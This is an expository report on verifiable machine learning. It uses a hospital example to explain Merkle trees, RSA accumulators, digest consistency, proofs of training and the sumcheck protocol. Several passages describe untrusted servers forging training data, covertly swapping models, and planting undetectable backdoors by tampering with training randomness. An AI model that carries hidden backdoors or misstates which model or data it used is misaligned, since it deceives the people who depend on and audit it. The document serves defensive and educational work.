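# Proving that a machine-learning computation used the committed data: authenticated data structures and verifiable computation

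## The parties, the claim and the basic tools

Verifiable machine learning, a field between cryptography and machine learning, studies how to check that a model, or an answer from a model, results from a stated computation on stated data. It draws on two older lines of work. Authenticated data structures let someone check answers about a collection of records against a digest, a short string that represents the whole collection. Verifiable computation lets someone check the result of a long calculation without repeating it. Together, they should let a data owner give records to an untrusted server and later get evidence that the server computed a model from exactly those records.

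Suppose a hospital has eight patient records but no machines to train on. It sends the records to a cloud server, which trains a model to predict how long patients will stay and returns the model as a file of numbers. Those numbers don't show which records the server used. The server may have dropped a few records to save work, changed a label, or mixed in another customer's data. It may also have run half the training steps it billed for, or trained nothing and returned a model it already had. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia and Wyllie, 2025) points out that clients who outsource training implicitly assume that the server will not deviate from their procedure. The tools in this field are meant to let clients check this instead of assuming it.

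### A training step, and why the model is poor evidence

Each record holds some features, the inputs, and a label, the answer the model should learn to give. In this example, the features are the numbers of a patient's earlier admissions and chronic conditions, and the label is the number of days in hospital. The first patient has features (1, 2) and label 2. The second has features (3, 4) and label 8. The other six records have the same form, but the arithmetic here does not use their values.

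The model multiplies the two features by two weights and adds the results. Training means finding weights that bring the predictions close to the labels, and the usual method is gradient descent. The server picks some starting weights, measures the error on a few records (a batch), works out which way each weight should move to shrink that error, and moves it a little. For a model this simple, with half the squared error as the measure, one step is

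new weights = old weights − η × average over the batch of (prediction − label) × features,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number fixed in advance.

The server starts from weights (1, 1) and takes the first two patients as the batch. The predictions are 3 and 7, so the errors are +1 and −1. Multiplying each error by its patient's features gives (1, 2) and (−3, −4), which average to (−1, −1). With η = 0.1, the new weights are (1.1, 1.1), and the mean squared error on the two patients falls from 1 to 0.89. The server processes all eight records in four steps of two records each. One pass through the records is an epoch, so ten epochs take forty steps.

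Suppose the server replaced those two patients with two invented ones, one with features (1, 1) and label 2, the other with features (2, 2) and label 5. The predictions are 2 and 4, and the errors are 0 and −1. The average gradient is again (−1, −1), so the resulting weights are exactly the same.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same model, so nobody can tell from the weights alone which one the trainer used. It concludes that an outsider can only audit the process, and names verifiable computation as a promising way to do so. Such forgeries later turned out to be less of a practical threat than they first looked. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing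 forged batches often miss the true update by several orders of magnitude more than ordinary hardware noise. Infinitely many exact forgeries may exist in theory, but finding one with legal pixel values and labels looks hard. (Forging is easy in the hospital example because the model has two weights and almost any small number passes for a feature.) This difficulty helps a checker who holds the full training log and can rerun steps from it, but it does little for someone who holds only the finished weights.

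Membership inference tests guess, from a model's behaviour on a record, whether that record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such a guess can never amount to proof for a large production model. A convincing test needs a known false-alarm rate, which depends on how the model would have behaved without the record, and outsiders cannot retrain the model to find out. The paper does allow exceptions. If a publisher stamps each article with a random nine-digit number, and the model assigns the true number a higher probability than every alternative, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a billion. Watermarks and long verbatim extracts can also work. But a number planted in the hospital's first record would show only that this record was used. It would not show whether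 the other seven were used, or whether records from outside the committed set were added.

Testing the model's behaviour is weaker still. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Whoever holds the backdoor's key can flip the model's output by changing an input very slightly. In one construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the hospital must fix the starting weights and the shuffling order as firmly as the records themselves. The paper lists verified delegation of training among the remedies, but cautions that it suits a server that supplies only computing power much better than one that also supplies the expertise and chooses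 the method.

### Who checks whom

Three roles recur throughout this report. The data owner provides the records for the computation and issues or approves the digest. The server stores the records and runs the computation. The other parties do not trust the server, so it must also prove what it did. The auditor checks the proof against the digest. *Authenticated Data Structures* (Tamassia, 2003) describes the same division between a source, a responder and a user. In its example, an investor reads a New York Stock Exchange quote on a broker's website. The investor trusts the exchange but not the website, so the website must send a proof along with the price. Machine learning uses the same three roles, but the query takes far more computation.

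A hospital that hires a server and checks the result is both the data owner and the auditor. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, treat this as the typical setting, with the client as verifier and the service provider as prover. Trust is simple in this setting because the hospital made the digest itself and, as owner, has no reason to mislead the auditor or hide records from it.

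When a developer has to satisfy a regulator about private data, the developer owns the records, makes the digest and runs the training. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit for this case. The developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. It then answers audit questions, such as whether the data contain a certain copyrighted work, with further proofs. However, the developer also has the most to gain from a false digest. Most of the literature openly sets this problem aside. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, assume that the trainer commits honestly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model a provider who can freely choose or forge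 the committed dataset, and ZkAudit offers no protection against poisoned data. This limit seems hard to avoid, because a mathematical proof can tie a model to a digest but cannot establish whether the records behind the digest describe real patients.

An outside auditor can also check owner and server together. A health regulator, for example, might take the digest from the hospital and the proof from the server. The hospital is then responsible for the records, which it cannot later swap undetected, and the server is responsible for the computation. This works well unless the two collude, in which case the regulator is in effect dealing with a single developer again. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) suggests that a regulator could also check a proof of training in private and issue the developer a certificate. The developer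 would then not have to publish the proof, which hides the data and weights but exposes the model's architecture and training procedure.

Researchers also have to state how badly each party may behave. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a common pairing of a malicious trainer and a semi-honest auditor. The trainer may depart from the protocol in any way. The auditor follows the procedure and reports the verdict truthfully, but tries to learn secrets from whatever it sees. Both have limited computing power. The model does not cover an auditor who takes a bribe to report "accept".

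### Three claims that can come apart

"This model was trained on the hospital's data" sounds like one claim. It is at least three:

1. These are the committed records.
2. This output follows from them.
3. This is the model now in use.

In the standard statement of a proof of training, due to Garg and colleagues, the prover claims to hold a dataset that matches one commitment and a model that matches another, and claims that running a stated algorithm on that dataset produced the model. The statement does not cover which model the server uses afterward. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that shows the checker a model with a patient's deleted record removed but keeps answering customers with the old model.

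There is evidence that some providers swap models in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. Eleven of them (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test of the model the reseller claimed to sell. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints are probabilistic, and grey-market resellers are a poor guide to ordinary cloud companies, so the failure rate is not a reliable estimate for the hospital's contractor. The results still show that the incentive to swap models is real. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes a cheaper model on only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. A single successful check is therefore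 weak evidence that the next answer comes from the promised model.

Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training confirms only that an honestly trained model exists. To show that each answer came from that model, a proof about the answer has to refer to the same committed weights as the proof of training. ZkAudit links the two proofs this way.

A system called a "proof of training" may not prove the second claim either. In the one by Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to a model, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the system proves the model's score on them. The proof doesn't involve the training data, so a hospital would learn how well the model performs but not whether the trainer used its records.

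### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits. Changing the second patient's label from 8 to 7 gives a very different hash. The most important property here is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, since there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as 256-bit outputs, but the generic way of finding one takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. A short hash can therefore stand for a large dataset. A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until a single root remains. The root also stands for the whole dataset, but it allows one record to be checked on its own.

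A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The hospital publishes a string now and can open it later to show which data it committed to. Binding means the hospital cannot open the string to different data. Hiding means the string reveals nothing about the data until the hospital opens it.

Collision resistance makes a plain hash binding but not hiding. If a record has two features that are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and a label that is a whole number from 0 to 30, only 3,100 records are possible, and anyone can hash them all and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by hashing each record together with a long random string that it keeps secret. Binding is enough when the hospital is its own auditor, but patient records also need hiding when the digest goes to outsiders.

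### What a proof has to guarantee

A proof concerns a public statement and a witness, which contains everything needed to show that the statement holds. In the hospital's case, the statement contains the digest, the exact training procedure and a commitment to the final weights. The witness contains the eight records, the random numbers and the weights after each of the forty steps. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training against a commitment that covers the training randomness as well as the data and the model. This addresses the worry about tampered random numbers only if the auditor also knows that the committed numbers were chosen at random.

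Completeness means that a server can always produce a proof the auditor accepts if it did the work correctly.

Soundness means that a server cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. A proof is sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against one with realistic resources. Most practical systems are arguments, though people call them proofs. Small risks add up over a long computation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs for D records and T training steps. With eight records and forty steps, the total is at most 168, so the chance that at least one fails is up to 168 times the chance that a single one does. The designer has to allow for this increase.

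Ordinary soundness is too weak for proving training on a hashed dataset. It guarantees only that the proven statement is true, and here the statement is "there exists a dataset with this digest that trains to this model". Because collisions exist, some unknown dataset with the right digest could well make the statement true even for a model that was not trained on the hospital's records. The auditor needs to know that the server actually has such a dataset. Knowledge soundness guarantees this, because any prover that can produce an acceptable proof must know a valid witness. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of a popular kind of decision-tree model, includes this requirement in its definition. Collision resistance then rules out a substituted dataset, because a server that knew a second dataset with the same digest would have found a collision.

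Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, someone without the records must be able to produce a fake transcript that no efficient observer can tell from a real one, which implies that the real one leaks nothing about the records. A hospital auditing its own contractor may not need this property, but a regulator often cannot audit a developer without it.

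Checking the proof must also take the auditor much less computation than training the model, since otherwise the auditor could just retrain it. Many systems achieve this with methods such as sumcheck and polynomial commitments, but the server may need a thousand or more times as much computation to produce the proof as to train the model.

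## How a digest binds a set of records

An authenticated data structure needs only one signature for the whole collection. If the hospital instead signed each record separately, anyone with its public key could confirm that a given record is genuine. But the server could still leave out record 5 unnoticed, and the old version of a record that the hospital has since corrected would still carry a valid signature. Separate signatures are also inefficient when data change quickly, as Tamassia notes for stock quotes.

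Tamassia's source, responder and user correspond to the data owner, the server and the auditor. After each update, the source issues a signed, time-stamped statement containing the digest of the current version of the collection. With every answer, the responder sends the latest signed statement and a proof, and the user checks the answer against them. The term "authenticated data structure" covers both the stored data and the procedures for querying, updating and verifying it. Since nobody has to trust the responders, the source can put copies on many machines without guarding any of them.

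### Building and checking a Merkle tree

The standard example is the Merkle tree. For the hospital's eight records, it looks like this:

```
                   root
              /            \
         h1234              h5678
         /   \              /   \
      h12     h34        h56     h78
      / \     / \        / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h5 is the hash of record 5, h56 is the hash of h5 followed by h6, and so on. The root is the digest. Building this tree takes fifteen hashes, and building one for n records takes 2n − 1 when n is a power of two.

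To prove that record 5 is in the set, the server sends the record and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. These are the siblings of the nodes on the way from record 5 to the root. The auditor computes

- h5 = H(record 5)
- h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
- h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one string after another. The auditor accepts if the last value equals the digest.

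The record's position determines which string comes first in each pair. Counting from zero, record 5 has index 4, which is 100 in binary. The auditor reads these digits from right to left, putting the running hash first for each 0 and second for each 1. This kind of membership proof therefore shows both that the record is in the list and where it is.

If the server has changed patient 5's label, the auditor computes a different h5, so h56, h5678 and the final value also differ. The check fails, even though the auditor never sees the other seven records.

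The proof contains one hash per level of the tree. For 2²⁰ records, a little over a million, it contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one more hash, or 32 bytes.

### Why nobody can open one position in two ways

A dishonest server could try to replace the true siblings with three other strings that lead from a false record to the right root. The following argument shows that finding such strings is at least as hard as finding a hash collision.

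Suppose the server has two valid proofs for position 5, one for the true record and one for a record with a different label. The auditor computes the values a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ in one check, from the leaf hash up to the root, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and b₃ in the other. Both checks succeed, so a₃ = b₃, which means there is a lowest level at which the two sequences agree.

If a₀ = b₀, two different records have the same hash, which is a collision. If the sequences first agree at some higher level j, then aⱼ₋₁ and bⱼ₋₁ differ. Because the position is the same, both went into the hash function on the same side, so two different inputs gave the same output, which is also a collision.

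Anyone who holds both proofs can find the collision by recomputing eight hashes, so a server that can't find collisions can't produce both proofs.

The argument holds even if a dishonest party built the tree. A developer that makes its own digest still can't open one position to two different records. It could, however, publish a random string as its digest, and then it would be unable to open any position.

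### Tree size, leaves and odd numbers

This argument assumes that both proofs pass through the same number of levels and that the auditor knows which strings are records and which are hashes. A careless design can break either condition, as Bitcoin's did. Bitcoin groups payments (transactions) into blocks, and a Merkle root represents the transactions in each block.

The hospital's tree, as described so far, has one of the same flaws. The string h5 ‖ h6 is 64 bytes long, and its hash is h56. A server could present those 64 bytes as a record, with h78 and h1234 as the proof. After two steps the auditor arrives at the correct root, so the check accepts a "record" that the hospital never had, even though the server has not found a collision.

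Random-looking bytes would not pass for a patient record, but an attacker can do more with this trick in Bitcoin. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* explains how a valid 64-byte transaction can also be read as a pair of hashes, one of which leads down to a payment that never took place. Full participants check every transaction and would reject the fake payment, but light clients can be fooled because they rely on Merkle proofs instead of checking whole blocks. Bitslog's *Leaf node weakness in bitcoin merkle tree design* (2018) estimated that an attack would cost about 3 million dollars. The weakness still matters for systems built on top of Bitcoin. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) shows how forged proofs could strip everyone of voting power in Core Chain, a network that relies on a Bitcoin light client.

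A single extra byte in each hash input prevents a record from passing for an inner node. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the current version of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its trees put a byte of value 0 in front of every record before hashing it and a byte of value 1 in front of every pair of hashes. The two inputs therefore start differently and could share a hash only through a collision.

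Fixing the number of records also helps, because the number determines the shape of the tree. An auditor who knows there are eight records expects exactly three siblings and rejects the two-step forgery. The number has to come from someone the auditor trusts, so the hospital should sign the pair (8, root) rather than the root alone.

Bitcoin's other flaw is its rule for levels of the tree with an odd number of hashes, which pairs the last hash with a copy of itself. *Full Disclosure* (Voight, 2012) showed that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root. Similarly, if the hospital had six records and used Bitcoin's rule, a server could add second copies of records 5 and 6, so that those patients count twice in the training, and still match the digest.

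In Bitcoin, an attacker could instead take a valid block, repeat a transaction in it without changing the root, and send the result to another computer on the network. That computer would reject the block as invalid, store its hash, and never request the valid version, which left it stuck at that point in the chain. Voight published the details after at least 80% of the network had protection. According to Bitcoin Optech, a variant returned to the main Bitcoin software in 2016, and developers found and fixed another in 2023.

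Laurie and colleagues avoid copies by splitting a list at the largest power of two smaller than its length. With seven records, the left half holds four and the right half three, and the hash of record 7 moves up one level unpaired. The proof for record 7 needs two hashes, h56 and h1234, while the proofs for the other six records need three each.

### Absence, ranges and updates

The hospital has to sort the records before building the tree if the server is to prove that a record is missing. Suppose the hospital sorts them by patient number, and the third and fourth leaves hold patients 131 and 150. To show that patient 140 is not in the set, the server sends membership proofs for those two leaves. Because the leaves are adjacent and the records are sorted, there can be no record for patient 140. The same method shows that an answer is complete. If the auditor asks for everyone numbered 120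 to 180, the server returns the matching leaves and the neighbour on either side, so the auditor can check that no record was left out. Tamassia lists authenticated structures for range queries like this one, and for questions about graphs and geometric objects.

These proofs of absence are reliable only if the leaves are sorted correctly. The hospital sorts its own records and has no reason to get the order wrong. A developer who builds its own tree could put patient 140 out of order at the far end, then produce a false proof that the patient is absent. The proofs also cover only exact matches. If the leaves are ordered by the contents of the records, someone can change one character of a record, include the changed version, and correctly prove that the original is absent.

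If the hospital corrects record 5, it only has to recompute h5, h56, h5678 and the root. It can do this without keeping the records. It asks the server for the old record 5 and its three sibling hashes, checks them against the digest it holds, and uses the same hashes with the corrected record to compute the new root.

When records are only added at the end, the server can also prove that it has not changed the earlier ones. Suppose the hospital had six records and now has eight. The server sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes h1234 with h56 to get the old root, then hashes h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, to get the new one. Both roots are computed from the same h1234 and h56, so the first six records are unchanged. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof needs at most one more hash than the number of levels, or 21 hashes for 2²⁰ records. Sorted trees are harder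 to update because new records belong in the middle, but Tamassia describes versions that still update in a number of steps proportional to log n.

### Proofs of constant size

An RSA accumulator replaces the tree with arithmetic on large numbers. Papamanthou, Tamassia and Triandopoulos (2009), in *Cryptographic Accumulators for Authenticated Hash Tables*, describe it as follows. The data owner picks two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N together with a base g. Each record eᵢ gets its own prime number rᵢ. The digest is

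g^(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) mod N,

the remainder after dividing that power of g by N. The membership proof for a record is the same expression with the record's own prime left out. The auditor raises the proof to the missing prime and checks that the result equals the digest.

Take N = 11 × 23 = 253 and g = 4, with three records that have the primes 3, 7 and 13. The digest is 4²⁷³ mod 253 = 174. The proof for the record with prime 7 is 4³⁹ mod 253 = 25, and 25⁷ mod 253 equals the digest, 174.

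With realistic numbers, forging a proof means solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard: given N and some number x, find a and y > 1 such that aʸ mod N = x. Anyone who knows the two secret primes can solve it easily. In the small example, someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can work out that 146¹⁷ mod 253 is also 174, so 146 would pass as a proof for a record with prime 17, which is not in the set. The hospital can safely generate N and keep the factors from the server. A developer that is both data owner and server can't safely generate N, because it would know the factors and could forge proofs.

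The proof has the same length however many records there are. With a 2,048-bit N, it takes 256 bytes, compared with 640 for the Merkle tree with a million records. But multiplication ignores order, so the accumulator commits to which records are in the collection and not to their sequence. Updates are also slow, because adding a record changes every other record's proof, and the obvious way to update them all takes at least n steps. Papamanthou and colleagues reduce this work by arranging accumulators in a shallow tree. Queries then take constant time, and updates take time proportional to n^ε × log n, where ε can be any fixed number between 0 and 1. They also note that no method built on hashing alone can do better than logarithmic complexity.

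Malvai, Falzon and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared more than 30 designs for authenticated dictionaries in *SoK*, a 2026 survey. These dictionaries are authenticated data structures that store a value under each key, such as a record under each patient number. In every known design, either lookups and updates both take around log n steps, or one takes constant time and the other takes around n. (The hash tables of Papamanthou and colleagues have faster updates than that, but they answer only whether an item is in a set.) Designs that assume an honest data owner are no faster in this sense than designs that trust nobody. The survey cites a lower bound that Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved in 2024: if one of the two operations takes constant time, the time for the other must grow as some power of n. It is still an open question whether lookups can be faster than log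 n while updates stay at log n.

This barrier matters less for a training set than for a messaging service with constant updates, because the hospital fixes its records once and the server then reads them many times. Computing 20 hashes per lookup is little work outside a proof system, but it adds more when the server has to prove those hashes along with the training.

### Old versions and conflicting digests

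Everything so far assumes that the auditor has the right digest. Two attacks exploit this assumption, and both work even when the membership proofs are correct.

Suppose the hospital finds that patient 2 stayed seven days, not eight. It corrects the label and signs a new digest. The server ignores the correction and keeps using the old records, digest and signature. Every proof it sends still verifies. The Merkle tree provides what Malvai and colleagues call value binding, which means that no efficient attacker can make two different values for the same key verify against the same digest. Value binding does not guarantee that the value is the latest one.

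How to prevent this depends on who is checking. Malvai and colleagues distinguish five trust models. In private outsourced storage, the data owner also queries the data, as when the hospital audits its own contractor. The hospital keeps the newest digest and discards the old one, so a proof against the old digest fails. In public outsourced storage, other people query the data, as when a regulator checks the server. The regulator doesn't hold a digest of its own, so it needs the signed timestamp from Tamassia's model and a rule such as "reject anything older than a day". The hospital must then sign a fresh statement every day even when nothing has changed, and the server can still use an old version undetected for up to a day.

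Unlike a stock quote, a training claim can remain valid after the records change. For example, the claim that a model was trained on the March records is still true in June. The claim should therefore name the version of the digest it refers to, and the auditor should decide whether that version is acceptable.

The other attack uses two digests at once. A developer that owns the data and makes the digests could show a regulator the digest of a clean dataset, and show a group of patients the digest of another dataset from which their records are missing. Each party would receive proofs that verify. Value binding does not prevent this, because it applies only to answers under a single digest. Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different views to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third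 party.

This problem is most serious in the survey's two transparency models, where there is no trusted data owner and the server signs its own digests. Outside auditors check the updates in one model, and users check them in the other. The usual response is a public bulletin board, where everyone sees the same digest. Designers have built such boards from blockchains, groups of witnesses who countersign each digest, and "gossip" protocols in which users compare the digests they have received. Users must compare them outside the server's channels, since a dishonest server could block or alter the messages.

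A developer who posts digests on a shared board can still mislead people with an oscillation attack. The developer publishes a new digest every day, leaving a certain patient's record out of the dataset on odd days and including it on even days. If the patient checks only on odd days and the regulator only on even days, the patient finds no record and the regulator sees a complete dataset, even though both see the same list of digests and every proof is correct.

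History binding rules this out. If one person verifies a key's history over a run of versions, and another verifies the key's value in one of those versions, their results must agree. The simplest way to get this property is to check the key in every version, including the even days. Each new digest includes a hash of the previous one to stop the server from hiding a version. Once two people's digests differ, all their later digests differ too, so one later comparison reveals the difference.

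The survey defines a stronger property, read-write consistency, which means that a lookup must return a value that an authorised writer put there. It requires writers to sign their changes. A hospital can do this, and so can several hospitals that pool records and each sign their own, which the survey calls the self-sovereign model. When a developer vouches for its own data, there is no independent writer, so history binding is the strongest property available. A patient who complains that the developer altered a record then has no cryptographic evidence that the change was unauthorised.

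It is unclear who would do all this checking. In most designs, an outside auditor's work grows with the number of new entries, and Malvai and colleagues found no settled way to pay for audits that almost never find anything wrong. They also found only a handful of deployments with a trusted data owner, and Amazon is phasing out one of them, its QLDB database.

### Committing to a training set

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose that model publishers use such structures to commit to their training data. A publisher would release a digest with the model. If a photographer later asked whether a certain picture was in the training set, the publisher could answer with a proof of membership or absence.

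Publishers usually want to keep their training data secret, but an ordinary sorted tree leaks some of it. A proof of absence reveals the neighbouring entries, and even a membership proof reveals an item's position in the order. In the proposal, the publisher hashes each item together with a random string, as in a hiding commitment, and chooses the item's place in the tree with a verifiable random function. The outputs of this function look random to anyone without its secret key, but the key's owner can prove that a given output is correct. To answer the photographer, the publisher computes where the picture would be, proves that this is the right place, and shows whether the picture is there.

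This also fixes the weakness of the sorted tree, because the publisher can't hide an item by putting it somewhere else. But the structure records a set rather than a list. Two identical items go in the same place, so the digest doesn't show how often an item occurs or the order of the items. Gradient descent depends on both, so a proof of training would have to establish them separately.

In a test using existing code from Parakeet, a system developed for WhatsApp, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds. Larger datasets did not fit in memory, though Meiklejohn and colleagues expect that disk storage would allow billions of entries. An entry can be a whole dataset as well as a single item. The paper describes many uses, including fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model, perhaps with only hundreds of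 extra images. The developer could prove that it added no new copyrighted images and leave questions about the original model to others.

Their paper states that the proofs mean little unless the digest represents the data used in training. A publisher could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. Similarly, the hospital's server could store all eight records, answer every query about them with a correct and up-to-date proof, and still train the model on invented patients. A membership proof shows only that a record is in the set, not that the server computed with it.

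## How a proof attests to the output of a computation

To show that it computed with particular data, the server writes the computation as a list of equations and proves that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The auditor checks the proof at a few random points instead of checking every equation.

### From a program to equations

Proof systems work over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The usual choice is the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, 166 becomes 65 (166 − 101) and −1 becomes 100 (−1 + 101). Real systems use much larger primes, from about 31 to 256 bits.

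An arithmetic circuit is a program made only of additions and multiplications over such a field. After one training step, the hospital's model has weights (1.1, 1.1). A field has no decimals, so the server stores each weight as a number of tenths, 11. For the first patient, with features (1, 2), the equations are

- m₁ = w₁ × 1
- m₂ = w₂ × 2
- p = m₁ + m₂

With w₁ = w₂ = 11, the prediction p is 33, which stands for 3.3 days. If the server keeps its model secret, the features and the prediction are public, and the witness contains w₁, w₂, m₁ and m₂. In the notation of Peng and colleagues, the server proves that it knows a witness w for which C(x, w) = 0, where x is the public input and C is the circuit.

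The server must translate other parts of a program into equations. It writes out every pass of a loop. For a choice between two results u and v, it adds a value b with the equation b × (1 − b) = 0, which forces b to be 0 or 1, and computes b × u + (1 − b) × v. To round the product 1.1 × 1.1 from 121 hundredths to tenths, the server supplies a quotient of 12 and a remainder of 1. It then proves that 121 = 10 × 12 + 1 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 9.

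If the translation into equations is careless, a false result can satisfy them. For example, the third equation holds modulo 101 for both p = 33 and p = 134. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the answers of language models over a field with about 2³¹ elements, and attaches a size limit to every equation. The longest sums in the model's linear layers add 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, so they stay below 2²⁹ and never wrap around.

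An auditor who checked every equation would do as much work as the server and would also see the whole witness. To shorten the check, a proof system encodes tables of numbers as polynomials, so that one wrong entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the field has 2¹²⁴ elements, comparing them at one random point misses a difference with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

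### The multilinear extension of a table

A table with 2ⁿ entries has n-bit addresses. Its multilinear extension is the only polynomial in n variables that has degree at most one in each variable and equals the table's entry at each address. For a table f, the formula is

f̃(r) = Σ f(b) × ∏ᵢ (bᵢrᵢ + (1 − bᵢ)(1 − rᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all addresses b. The product is 1 when r = b and 0 when r is any other address.

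Suppose matrix A holds the features of the hospital's first two patients, one per row, and matrix B holds two candidate sets of weights, one per column. The server returns their product C, which contains the predictions:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Numbering the rows and columns 0 and 1, the extension of C is

C̃(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

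At (0, 0) this gives 19, and at (1, 1) it gives 50. At (3, 5) it gives 166, which is 65 modulo 101. The matrix has no row 3 or column 5, but this value depends on all four of its entries.

If the server changes the 50 to 51, the extension grows by xy. This increase is zero only when x or y is zero, which happens at 201 of the 10,201 possible points, so checking the extension at a random point reveals the change about 98% of the time. Checking one of the four entries at random would reveal it only 25% of the time. With a million entries, a spot check would almost certainly miss a single wrong one, while checking the extension at a random point in a large field would almost certainly catch it.

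### Sumcheck and the matrix product

The auditor still has to find out whether 65 is the right value for the true product, without multiplying the matrices. Each entry of C is a sum over the columns of A, and the extensions obey the same rule:

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0) × B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1) × B̃(1, y).

Both sides have degree at most one in x and in y, and they agree at the four addresses, so they agree everywhere.

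The sumcheck protocol lets a server prove the value of a sum of this kind. The server claims that g(x₁, …, xₙ), a polynomial of degree at most d in each variable, sums to c over all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones.

1. The server sends a polynomial g₁(X), which is the same sum with the first variable left open.
2. The auditor checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c. It then picks a random number r₁ and sends it to the server.
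3. The claim is now that the sum with x₁ fixed at r₁ equals g₁(r₁). It has half as many terms, and the two parties treat the next variable in the same way.
4. After n rounds every variable has a fixed value. The auditor checks that g(r₁, …, rₙ) equals the value left over from the last round.

For the matrices, the extensions are Ã(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k and B̃(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y. At the auditor's point (3, 5) they become 7 + k and 10 + 2k. The sum has two terms, so there is one round. The server sends

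g(X) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 2X² + 24X + 70.

The auditor computes g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, which matches the value of C̃. It then picks the challenge 4 and computes g(4) = 198, which equals Ã(3, 4) × B̃(4, 5) = 11 × 18, as required.

Suppose the server returned 51 instead of 50. The extension of the false table at (3, 5) is 181, or 80 modulo 101. The true g still adds up to 65, so the server has to send a different polynomial, for example 2X² + 39X + 70, which does add up to 80. At the challenge 4, this gives 258, or 56 modulo 101. The auditor rejects it because it expects 11 × 18 = 198, or 97 modulo 101.

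The false polynomial and the true one have degree 2, so they agree at no more than two of the 101 possible challenges. A server can reach that maximum by adding 65(X − 2)(X − 3) to the true polynomial. The result also sums to 80 and passes when the challenge is 2 or 3. Together, these two challenges and the 201 points where the change disappears give the false claim at most a 3.9% probability of passing. In a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, the size that Solberg uses for these challenges, the probability falls to about 2⁻¹²².

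With four features per patient, there are two rounds. For example, features (1, 2, 3, 4) and weights (5, 6, 7, 8) give a prediction of 70. The server sends 8X² + 28X + 17, whose values at 0 and 1 are 17 and 53, the two halves of the sum, which add up to 70. The auditor picks 2, which gives 105. The server then sends Y² + 14Y + 45, whose values at 0 and 1 are 45 and 60, which add up to 105. The auditor picks 3, gets 96, and checks that this equals the product of the two extensions at (2, 3), which is 8 × 12. In general, a false sum passes all n rounds with probability at most nd divided by the size of the field.

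Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. To check the product C, the auditor needs only ten rounds of sumcheck and a few million operations to evaluate the extensions of the three matrices. After computing C, the server also needs only millions of additional operations.

### Chaining the layers of a network

In a neural network, the matrix A is usually the output of an earlier layer. The auditor does not hold it, so they can't confirm that Ã(3, 4) = 11. The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, treats that value as a claim about the earlier layer and uses another sumcheck to reduce it to a claim about the layer before that. The protocol repeats this step backward through the network until the remaining claims concern only the network's inputs and weights.

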